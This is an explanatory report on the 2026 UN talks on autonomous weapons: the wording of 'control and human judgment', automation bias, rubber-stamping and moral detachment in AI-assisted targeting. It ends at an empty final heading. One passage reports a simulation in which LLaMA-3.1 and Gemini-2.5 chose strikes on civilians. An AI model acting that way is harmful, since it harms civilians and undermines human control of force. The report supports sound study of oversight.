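The draft also applies only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. It therefore does not cover a case in which an analyst has thirty seconds to approve a strike that a program has recommended. The word "meaningful" does not appear in the draft, although some delegations and campaigners continued to use it during the meetings.

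### Why "control" moved to the front

The December draft was provisional, opening with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. UNODA (2026) lists a further version in June, a draft final report in July and additional suggestions from the chair for the last session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. The chair's suggestions changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment".

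The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of one afternoon's debate about the change. Speech-recognition software produced it, and the UN does not treat it as an official record. The transcript has obvious errors, such as "laws" for LAWS, so it is better evidence of what delegations argued than of their exact words.

"Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the older phrase but only to "judgment" in the newer one. Israel supported the change for roughly this reason. Its representative recalled that some states, including Israel, had objected to the older phrase because coupling the two ideas strongly suggested a requirement for ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Israel held that people can exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising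 it throughout.

The United Kingdom also supported the new order, but for a different reason. It argued that armed forces control their weapons and personnel in many ways, and that a human acting at a particular moment is only one of them. On its account, people judge what the law requires and then use control measures to carry out that judgment.

Pakistan described the relation between judgment and control much as Britain did, but preferred the older phrase. It argued that judgment comes first and control puts it into effect, so the words should follow that order. It also worried that "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine might control itself. In practice, people limit where and how long the weapon operates and keep the ability to switch it off. The British and Pakistani positions show that the disagreement over word order was mainly about whether "human" had to be attached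 to "control", and had little to do with which step comes first.

Norway was sceptical too and said even "human judgment and control" had been a major concession. Greece and Canada preferred the older phrase but could accept the new one. Greece was satisfied that the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada would accept the new phrase only if the chair kept a passage on the human role in deciding how much control the law requires.

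According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), international humanitarian law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing duties to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A commander might control the effects of a weapon that nobody can recall, for example by confining it to an empty stretch of sea, but only as long as the sea stays empty.

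### Care or capacity?

The sentence after the new phrase was more contentious than the phrase itself. The chair's version let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would be lawful. Norway feared that this would make a decision before activation sufficient in every case. It said that the duty of constant care to spare civilians requires armed forces to reassess as circumstances change.

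Pakistan objected that a state could meet the whole requirement by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The United States had also proposed that people should give effect to their judgments, including through measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but thought the two countries disagreed about whether acting diligently was enough.

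Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for enemy radars in an area that reconnaissance has shown to be free of civilians. An hour later a column of refugees enters the area, but the drone has no communications link, so the commander cannot intervene. Under the chair's sentence, the commander's earlier determination might suffice. Ireland had proposed instead that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the operation, and Norway wanted to add an explicit reference to reassessment. Under their wording, the missing link would be a serious problem unless some other limit, such as a short timer, served the same purpose.

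Singapore objected that Ireland's wording would be impossible to follow in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant direct control, but that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. This only partly answers the objection, because it leaves open when the law requires a fresh judgment during an attack lasting a few seconds. Israel objected that even the chair's sentence might require a human determination for each use, which Israel said IHL does not.

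Nigeria and Bangladesh came closest to describing rubber-stamping, though neither asked for a minimum amount of time. Nigeria did not want "indirect" control to permit nominal or ineffective human involvement, and Bangladesh did not want involvement to become merely remote or procedural.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that included the words "as feasible" in the next paragraph, on the factors people should consider when exercising judgment. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Sri Lanka objected that a state in a highly intense operation could then treat monitoring as infeasible and let algorithms act without it. This argument was among the most directly concerned with tempo in these debates. The law on precautions already uses the word "feasible", but Sri Lanka's worry is reasonable where the force itself chose the pace.

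Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties or suggestions. The ICRC considered all of them necessary in some form because they were already very general. Israel saw them as practical tools to use where appropriate, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That ambiguity made agreement easier, but it also means that states can accept the same list and still disagree about whether they must follow it.

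The chair had meanwhile dropped the number of engagements from the suggested list, apparently because the "scale" of an operation already covered it. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that limiting how many engagements a weapon can carry out before someone must reauthorise it is a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intentions.

### The clause on automation bias

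Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Under the December draft, states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Automation bias is the only psychological failure the draft names. A separate clause deals with unintended bias, including bias in data.

In the revised draft of 3 September, "as feasible" replaced "as much as possible" in both clauses. The United Kingdom thought this might change the meaning. A state that must reduce bias as much as possible has to aim for the best result it can get, but one that takes feasible measures may be able to stop at whatever is convenient. Switzerland shared this concern, and Belgium wanted the old wording back. Norway doubted that "feasible" was useful, because states that only "should" do something are under no obligation anyway.

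The chair offered to restore the older qualifier. The United States disliked that one too and proposed having none. The United Kingdom agreed, and the chair removed the qualifier. By that evening, this change had made the clause slightly stronger on paper than it had been in December.

The wording was still not agreed, because the United States had reserved its position on both bias clauses and on the paragraph before them. It wanted each to state that its purpose was compliance with IHL. Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were willing to consider this, though Switzerland pointed out that measures states only "should" take could also serve other purposes. A clause concerned only with legal compliance might not cover an operator who trusts a faulty sensor and wastes a missile on an empty field, because that mistake shows automation bias without breaking IHL.

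Delegations did much of the remaining drafting in informal meetings, and the published accounts of the result do not mention the clause. Human Rights Watch does not include automation bias in its list of the main deletions from the adopted report, and *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a German news report from heise online, does not list it among the missing safeguards. The chair later said that the report contains a broad range of measures to reduce risk, the category to which the clause belonged. These accounts suggest that the clause survived, but only the text of the final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, can confirm it.

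Automation bias is an obvious danger when a person checks a machine's recommendations one after another, but the GGE's text does not cover software that only recommends targets. If the clause on automation bias did survive, then for the weapons the text does cover, it would matter mainly when people plan a mission, decide to activate the weapon or supervise it with a veto.

### What the September report contains

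The text was still unfinished on the Friday evening, so the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official adoption date of the GGE's report is therefore 4 September, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

The final text kept the new word order. In the United Nations transcript of the last evening, Türkiye describes the text as using "control and human judgment" throughout. The chair summarised the report a few days later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to this summary, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. The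 summary does not show whether the report uses Pakistan's "capacity" or the chair's "determination".

Human Rights Watch calls the report "significantly watered down". It says Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the text now refers only to IHL rather than to all international law. The chair's summary is a little broader, since "international law applicable in armed conflict" can include rules outside IHL. This wording resembles a formula the United States had suggested, which Norway had said meant much the same as the one Norway preferred.

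The removal of predictability from the text is relevant to speed because, if nobody can intervene once a weapon is operating, the people who launch it have to rely on their forecast of what it will do. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Türkiye had already warned that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan said that it was not asking for absolute predictability and would accept a qualifier. Israel and the United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph, and Israel objected that it was unclear what standards such terms set. According to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons.

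The report also defines the weapons by their capabilities. The chair stated for the record that their purpose or primary function does not matter. This definition could classify some weapons differently from the Pentagon's approach. A drone like the Altius, which can technically complete an attack alone, might count as autonomous for the GGE even when its operators approve every target.

The GGE adopted an idea close to the American "specific target group". The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects objects from a general category still counts as autonomous. A swarm that hunts for any tank in an area after the original formation has scattered would probably count as autonomous too.

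Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other states need not share this interpretation, but it shows that a government may accept the phrase and think it has conceded little. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It still regarded the common understanding as a considerable achievement.

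### The same words, different policies

There is no common European wording. Austria says that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Norway considers the word "human" in "human control" very important, while the United Kingdom was content to drop it. The German Foreign Office told heise online that guaranteeing human control is absolutely necessary. The ministry wants to ban fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and regulate weapons with autonomous functions. A gun that a ship's crew can switch on and off would presumably be regulated rather than banned, however quickly it fires.

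Russia accepts the term "human control". At the September preparatory meeting it called such control an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. It also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States has resisted the word "control", yet Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries favour national guidelines over binding international rules. Whether a government accepts the word is therefore a poor guide to what it will agree to do. At the same meeting, China welcomed the report and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, but did not propose its own wording on human control.

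### The mandate to 2028

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference, which CCW members hold about every five years, endorse the group's elements and decide on further work. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 CCW members in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed such negotiations before the conference in November, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story.

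Delegations again settled the wording by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". Other accounts give the verb as "elaborate". The United States had wanted five years for this work, according to heise online, but the conference set two.

The mandate allows the GGE to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The September elements do not predetermine the result of future discussions, so delegations can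 reopen both the phrase "control and human judgment" and the measures under it before the mandate ends in 2028.

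## What is automation bias, and is it caused by speed?

The term "automation bias", which the GGE's drafts use, is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in the 1990s, in research for NASA on aircraft cockpits. The aviation industry had given computers more of the pilot's work, such as navigating and detecting faults, partly because human error had caused so many accidents. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers were also creating new kinds of error.

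Under one definition, people show automation bias when they use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Researchers still quote this definition, for instance in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software.

### Commission and omission errors

A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose targeting software misidentifies a lorry as a rocket launcher, while live drone video on the next screen shows men unloading furniture from it. An analyst who approves a strike on the lorry without looking at the video makes a commission error. So does one who sees the furniture and approves the strike anyway.

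An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the software is meant to warn of hospitals near a target, but its map lacks a clinic that opened last month. The video shows patients queuing outside. Seeing no warning, the analyst approves the strike without examining the street.

In both examples the analyst had video that could have revealed the mistake. An analyst who saw only the software's summary would have nothing to check it against, so following it would be dependence rather than bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin made a similar distinction in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They tested cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on identifying aircraft with advice from an algorithm, and counted automation bias only in rounds where the cadets could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

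A wrong approval does not prove automation bias, since the analyst might have made the same mistake unaided. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of medical research, proposed a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person had the right answer and changed it to the machine's wrong one. This is a clear test of commission errors, but it leaves out omission errors. It also leaves out people who never form their own view, which is a common worry about targeting software.

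In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka examined whether people make commission errors because they fail to look at other evidence or because they look at it and discount it. Students in a simulated cockpit often followed an automated aid when it contradicted their instruments, even though the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. On average they underestimated the aid's reliability, so they could follow it without believing it was infallible. But when Skitka gave people written scenarios that presented both sources side by side, with the reliability of each, the preference for the computer disappeared. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at the other evidence.

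This cannot be the whole explanation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person before seeing a facial recognition program's decision. Some who had answered correctly switched to the program's wrong answer, most often when they had been guessing. They had looked at the evidence but were not confident enough in their own judgment to overrule the program.

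### Complacency, aversion and biased software

Automation complacency occurs when an operator monitors a system poorly because they assume it is working. A sailor who supervises a defensive gun and stops watching for faults after months without one is complacent. The term fits supervision best, while "automation bias" fits decisions based on a machine's advice. Omission errors can count as either. For example, the analyst who overlooked the clinic also failed to monitor the software.

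Skitka argued that automation bias is more than general complacency, because students with an automated aid missed far more of the events the aid failed to flag than students doing the same task without one. This is good evidence that the aid caused the lapses, but it does not separate automation bias from complacency that automation itself produces. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity.

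Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people trust their own judgment over a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A measure that only makes people more suspicious, without helping them tell good advice from bad, will replace one mistake with the other, because an analyst who distrusts everything the software produces will also ignore a correct warning about a hospital.

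Algorithmic bias is a fault in the system, not its user. A program that mistakes farmers' tools for rifles because it learned from too few pictures of farmers is biased whether or not anybody believes it. Automation bias occurs when an analyst accepts the program's label without looking at the picture. Better training data would reduce the program's mistakes, but it could also make the analyst less likely to catch those that remain. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

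### The case for blaming speed

Speed may cause automation bias because checking a recommendation takes time, so accepting the machine's answer becomes more attractive when time is short. Goddard and colleagues list time pressure among the conditions that strain people's mental resources and affect the bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe how the need to decide faster leads military officers to delegate decisions to software even if they know it makes errors. Their experiment could not test this properly, because the cadets had a time limit of seven or ten seconds in every scored round.

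Other experiments show that people do rely on automation more when they are in a hurry. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found this in a simulated drone task where automation helped people detect targets. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning missile strikes used automation more often under time pressure, although their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

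If haste worsens a person's judgment but not the machine's, it can be sensible to trust the machine more, so greater reliance is not necessarily bias. In the drone task, it improved results when the automation was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and colleagues even suggested that time pressure might help stop people from under-using reliable automation (algorithm aversion). To show that speed increases automation bias, an experiment has to show that hurried people accept more of the machine's mistakes.

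The evidence that speed causes automation bias is weaker. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces only briefly, but did not accept significantly more of the program's errors. The program made so few errors that the experiment could have missed a real effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts did not abandon correct assessments for wrong AI advice more often under a countdown, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Speed may therefore have made the bias more severe but not more frequent.

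A countdown is also an imperfect imitation of pressure at work. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier report on the same experiment, that real deadlines come from the volume of samples pathologists have to assess. An analyst with a long list of targets is in a similar position, and a short experiment with a timer may not capture the effects of working under that pressure for several hours.

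### The case against

Mosier and Skitka do not mention time in their definition, and people show the bias even when they are not especially rushed. Hua's participants accepted some of the program's errors even when they had ten seconds to look at the faces, although people usually need only five or six for this kind of task. Lyell and Coiera found the bias in people who had a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the machine's answer was hard to verify. They associate the bias with mental load in general, but more load does not always produce more errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing mistakes, neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected the bias.

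A better explanation is that people skip checks that seem like more trouble than they are worth, and time is only part of the trouble. An analyst with a free afternoon might not bother to test a recommendation if that means requesting another drone flight or reading hundreds of intercepted messages, while an analyst with ten seconds might notice a red cross on the roof because it is right next to the proposed aim point. Even an easy check can seem pointless if the software has been right 200 times in a row.

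Speed can therefore aggravate automation bias, but it is not part of what the term means. A case of automation bias is a speed-related failure only if haste or the number of decisions contributed to it.

A rule meant to give people longer to decide has to require that separately from any duty to mitigate automation bias. A government could meet such a duty by running a training course and redesigning a screen, and still give its analysts 20 seconds for each target. Giving an analyst 30 minutes instead of 30 seconds would make a proper check possible, but the analyst could spend all of it rereading the software's summary.

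### How campaigners and governments use the term

The GGE's drafts discuss automation bias near bias in the weapons themselves, and the shared word "bias" makes the two easy to confuse. Article 36 (2025), in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, told delegations that automation bias is a "completely different issue". Article 36 associated the term with risks to meaningful control and with "nominal human decision-making", where a person decides in name only.

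The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots took a similar position in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March 2026 session. It called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and to upholding international law, and it recommended "algorithmic bias" as the term for prejudice built into a system. It also asked states to discuss where automation bias would arise in the use of an autonomous weapon. One such point is planning, when someone may accept a program's assessment that an area is free of civilians.

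Governments also use the term outside the GGE. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the declaration urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand what the systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. Like the two campaign groups' statements, this provision does not tie the bias to speed.

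Many writers use the term more loosely than Mosier and Skitka did. Goddard and colleagues define it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use nearly the same definition and warn that the bias erodes a user's ability to "meaningfully control" an AI system. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, applies it to "overreliance and inappropriate offloading of judgment to machines".

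The loose definition covers failures with different causes. Suppose a commander orders analysts to approve every target that the software scores above 90%. The force may well be relying on the software too much, but an analyst who obeys is following an order, not taking a mental shortcut. Teaching the analyst about automation bias would achieve little unless the commander also changed the order.

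### Remedies

The Political Declaration recommends training as the remedy, for users who do not know how the machine can fail or how readily people follow it. Skitka compared different instructions and found that telling students they must verify the aid's directives made no difference. Explaining commission and omission errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a recommendation gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for a problem the machine has missed.

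Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if training can reduce the bias without eliminating it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are more hopeful, because the cadets in their study were less prone to the bias than civilians of similar age and education. They suggest that military education may help, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, before anyone offered them advice, so they may have needed less help.

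Interface design can make checking easier. Skitka's results from written scenarios suggest displaying other evidence as prominently as the recommendation. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's directives did not help, perhaps because it reminded students to check without making the check any easier. Goddard and colleagues mention changing where the advice appears on the screen and providing information instead of a recommendation. For example, a targeting program could report that a suspect's phone has appeared at an address without proposing a strike.

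Giving users more information about the recommendation itself is less certain to help. Goddard and colleagues list up-to-date confidence levels as a possible remedy. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles, found that greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately but showing its confidence did not. Romeo and Conti found that explanations are often not enough to reduce the bias, and that very technical or very simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users. They favour designs that get users to verify the output independently.

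Armed forces often require more than one person to approve a strike, but a second person may add little protection. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a second person whose only job was to check might do better.

Another option is to hide the machine's advice until the user has recorded a judgment. This forces people to look at the evidence, which Skitka thought they were failing to do. It does not stop them from changing their minds afterwards, as Hua's participants did. With targeting software, the analyst's judgment would also be only partly independent, because the program has already chosen which house to show. And assessing every house unaided would take much of the time the software was supposed to save.

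Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on users. For a team of analysts, this could mean simpler checks, more staff or fewer targets a day. This remedy is the one most closely connected with speed, and an army that bought the software to operate faster may be reluctant to adopt it.

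## What is it called when people approve attacks too quickly or feel detached from them?

An analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house may have trusted the software too much, which is called automation bias. But the analyst may also have doubted the software and approved the strike anyway because the list was long and a superior was waiting, or may have felt that the computer had made the decision and that the people in the house were somebody else's concern. Writers on military technology have several terms for these other failures. Some concern scrutiny, which is how well a person examines an attack before approving it, and others concern moral engagement, which is whether they feel responsible for it.

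### Rubber-stamping and nominal control

Approving a recommendation without examining it is called rubber-stamping. The expression is ordinary English and much older than military AI. Amoroso and colleagues use it for approving targets that software has listed, and call the result a "procedural façade of control".

Besides haste, they identify causes that could operate even when an analyst has plenty of time for each target. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, they point out that an analyst who wrongly overrules the software will get the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. Junior analysts may copy superiors who approve freely. People also tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. The list of targets is already on the screen, but the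 analyst has to look for reasons to reject one.

"Nominal" control means control in name only. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that adding a person at the end of an automated process gives only the "nominal appearance" of meaningful human control, and that this person may be "ornamental". ARI, an American advocacy group, gives an example in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. A naval officer's screen shows 94% confidence that an attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier's escort group. The officer approves the strike, with time to read the score but not to ask what the other 6% contains or whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat really comes from it.

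Rubber-stamping is something a person does, while nominal control is a feature of the job. Many writers treat the two as the same thing, which is usually harmless. The officer in ARI's example may be trying hard, and an order to be more careful would not help, because the job allows only nominal control. A bored analyst who approves a list unread on a free afternoon is rubber-stamping, even though the job allows real control.

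### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists call it "cognitive offloading" when people hand mental work to something outside their heads, for example by writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Kahn points out that armed forces have long done this on purpose, although the term often sounds like an accusation in the military debate. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release the bombs so that the bombardier did not have to. Pilots of the F/A-18, an American carrier jet, must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

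Kahn objects to offloading too much, or the wrong things. Ideally, software would take over the technical detail and leave people more time for questions such as whether an attack is lawful. If a program calculates the blast radius, an analyst gains a few minutes to find out who is in the building. But if the program also decides whether the expected harm is excessive and the analyst simply accepts the answer, the analyst has little left to judge. A faster pace gives people more reason to offload, but the term "offloading" also covers slow work and does not by itself mean that anything has gone wrong.

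### Options the commander never sees

A commander who examines every option carefully can still lose some control if software chose the options. A short teaching note from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can "quietly shrink command choice" by filtering options before leaders decide. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes software that only organises battlefield information from software that also proposes courses of action, which "reshapes the decision space".

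Suppose a program offers a commander three ways to stop a convoy: bomb a bridge, bomb a road junction or destroy the convoy's fuel depot. The program ranks options by how quickly they work, so it has left out a fourth, waiting until the convoy has left the town. The commander spends an hour comparing the three, which is not rubber-stamping, but another hour would help only if the commander used it to think beyond the list. Human staff officers have always narrowed a commander's options too, but a commander can ask them what they left out and why.

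In 90 simulated crises, Drinkall found that Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. Both models are now outdated, and they chose actions themselves rather than drafting options for a person. Still, the gap suggests that the options a commander sees could depend heavily on which model the force has bought.

This failure has no settled name. Drinkall calls the ability it threatens "meaningful human deliberation", meaning that an operator can critically assess and compare the machine's proposals, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. But the commander in the example could meet this standard by comparing the three proposals well, without ever thinking of the fourth.

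### Two reviewers and a thousand targets

Suppose two reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, without breaks, checking targets that software recommends. Together they have 57,600 seconds. If the software recommends 100 targets a day and only one reviewer checks each target, they can spend 576 seconds, or nearly ten minutes, on each. If it recommends 1,000, they have about 58 seconds for each. If both reviewers must approve all 1,000, they have about 29 seconds for each.

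None of these decisions has to be urgent, so either reviewer could spend half an hour on a doubtful house by taking less than two seconds from the review of each of the other 999 targets. But it is hard to know which house deserves the half hour. The reviewer can investigate, which is likely to take more than 58 seconds, or rely on the software's confidence score, which is part of what the reviewer is supposed to be checking.

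A ship's crew with ten seconds to react to a missile has a different problem, because the incoming missile limits their time and they may die if they wait. The reviewers face what Amoroso and colleagues would call induced scarcity. Having twenty reviewers or limiting targets to 100 a day would restore their ten minutes.

A rule designed for the crew's problem may therefore not solve the reviewers' problem. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. It bases the figure partly on studies in which drivers taking back control from automated cars could barely grasp the situation in less than three seconds. Five seconds might help the naval officer a little. But two reviewers who waited five seconds on every target could still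 approve 11,520 a day, so controlling the volume would require a limit on targets per reviewer.

Devitt noted in 2023 that research on human attention had mostly recommended changing the interface or the division of tasks rather than the tempo of operations.

### Moral buffers

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a moral buffer as a form of psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. An earlier article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, had the term in its title.

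Cummings thinks a computer can create this distance partly by keeping the victims remote. The evidence includes Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% did when the victim was somewhere else. This comparison doesn't test whether the time people had to decide made a difference.

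Users may also start to treat the computer as the decision-maker. Cummings's example is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation, but a doctor could come to feel that the computer had turned off the life support. Cummings also criticises a military planning program that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because the dog could make planning an attack feel like a game.

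Cummings also suggests that people can offload responsibility onto a computer, which is different from offloading a calculation. A bombardier whose bombsight calculated the release point could still feel responsible for the bomb.

Speed plays a smaller part in this account. Cummings tells designers to watch for buffering when an interface demands a very quick decision. Cummings also warns that commanders who see the computer as the moral agent may be tempted to redirect missiles in flight without careful thought, whereas older missiles needed months of planning and could not change course after launch. In that example, detachment leads to haste rather than resulting from it.

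### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement is broader and does not depend on machines. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, argues that people usually avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but can switch off this self-censure. They may tell themselves the cause is noble, describe bombing as "servicing the target", say they were following orders, ignore the harm or regard the victims as less than human. Cummings considers moral disengagement related to but distinct from a moral buffer, which is an interface or process that makes it easier to disengage.

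In Bandura's account of moral disengagement, people find it easier to harm others when their actions are "physically and temporally remote" from the effects. A faster strike shortens the time between the decision and the deaths, so on this point alone, speed should make disengagement harder.

High tempo could matter more because it increases repetition. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped condemned prisoners' legs to the chair. The guard used to think about it at home afterwards, but over 126 executions it became "just another job". A reviewer who had 58 seconds per target would make 126 decisions in about two hours. It is an open question whether approving targets on a screen numbs people in the same way, and whether the numbing depends on the number of decisions or on the years spent making them.

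Researchers dispute even the link between distance and detachment. Bandura applied his theory of moral disengagement to drones in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017). Peter Lee, an ethicist who has done field research with British drone crews, objected in *Drone crews and moral engagement* (2017) that Bandura had assumed a narrow and illegitimate use of American drones, when other countries' crews operate under the law of armed conflict. Bandura replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017) that people can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the killing it involves. That is plausible, and if true, asking crews whether they care about the mission cannot settle the dispute. Lee later told an interviewer, in Brookman-Byrne's *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (2020), that crews respond to killing in a range of ways.

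### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is a much slower process. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that soldiers learn to use force ethically by repeatedly making decisions about it. If machines take over those decisions, soldiers may lose the skill, much as machinists' skills lost value when factories automated their tools. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, still describes the danger as a loss of virtues that soldiers normally acquire through repetition on the job.

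Vallor gives speed a role in deskilling. A supervisor who has a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or who monitors hundreds of drones at once, cannot investigate or reflect, and so learns little about judging when force is justified. But the damage comes from years without practice, so an extra ten minutes would not give a deskilled officer the missing skill. Vallor also thinks a person with enough experience can often make good moral judgments quickly.

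Bandura and Vallor are talking about different activities, which is why they seem to expect opposite things from repetition. Bandura's guard repeated a harmful act until the discomfort faded, while Vallor's soldiers repeat judgments and learn from their mistakes. A reviewer who clicks through 500 targets a day hardly practices judgment at all, despite getting plenty of practice at approving.

### Is there such a thing as "speed-induced detachment"?

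"Speed-induced detachment" does not seem to be an established term for a loss of moral engagement caused by haste. Cummings, Bandura and Vallor do not define it, and their explanations focus mainly on distance, interfaces, self-justification and lost practice. Other writers may have used the phrase in passing, but it is safer to treat it as a description that assumes speed is the cause.

An experiment could test that assumption. Researchers could ask people to review simulated strikes using the same screen and software, and randomly give some 30 seconds per target and others ten minutes. The assignment has to be random because people who already feel detached may decide faster. The researchers would also have to measure detachment, for example by asking participants how responsible they feel and whether they want to know what happened afterwards. Counting mistakes would not be enough, since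 a hurried person can make a terrible mistake and feel dreadful about it. To separate haste from repetition, the researchers could give one group 20 targets and another 200, with the same time per target.

Bandura's work gives some reason to expect an effect. He argues that people hold back from harming someone they see as a fellow human being, and a reviewer with 58 seconds has little chance to learn anything about the family in a house. But *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, says there is little research on how autonomous weapons affect their users morally and psychologically.

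### Who gets the blame

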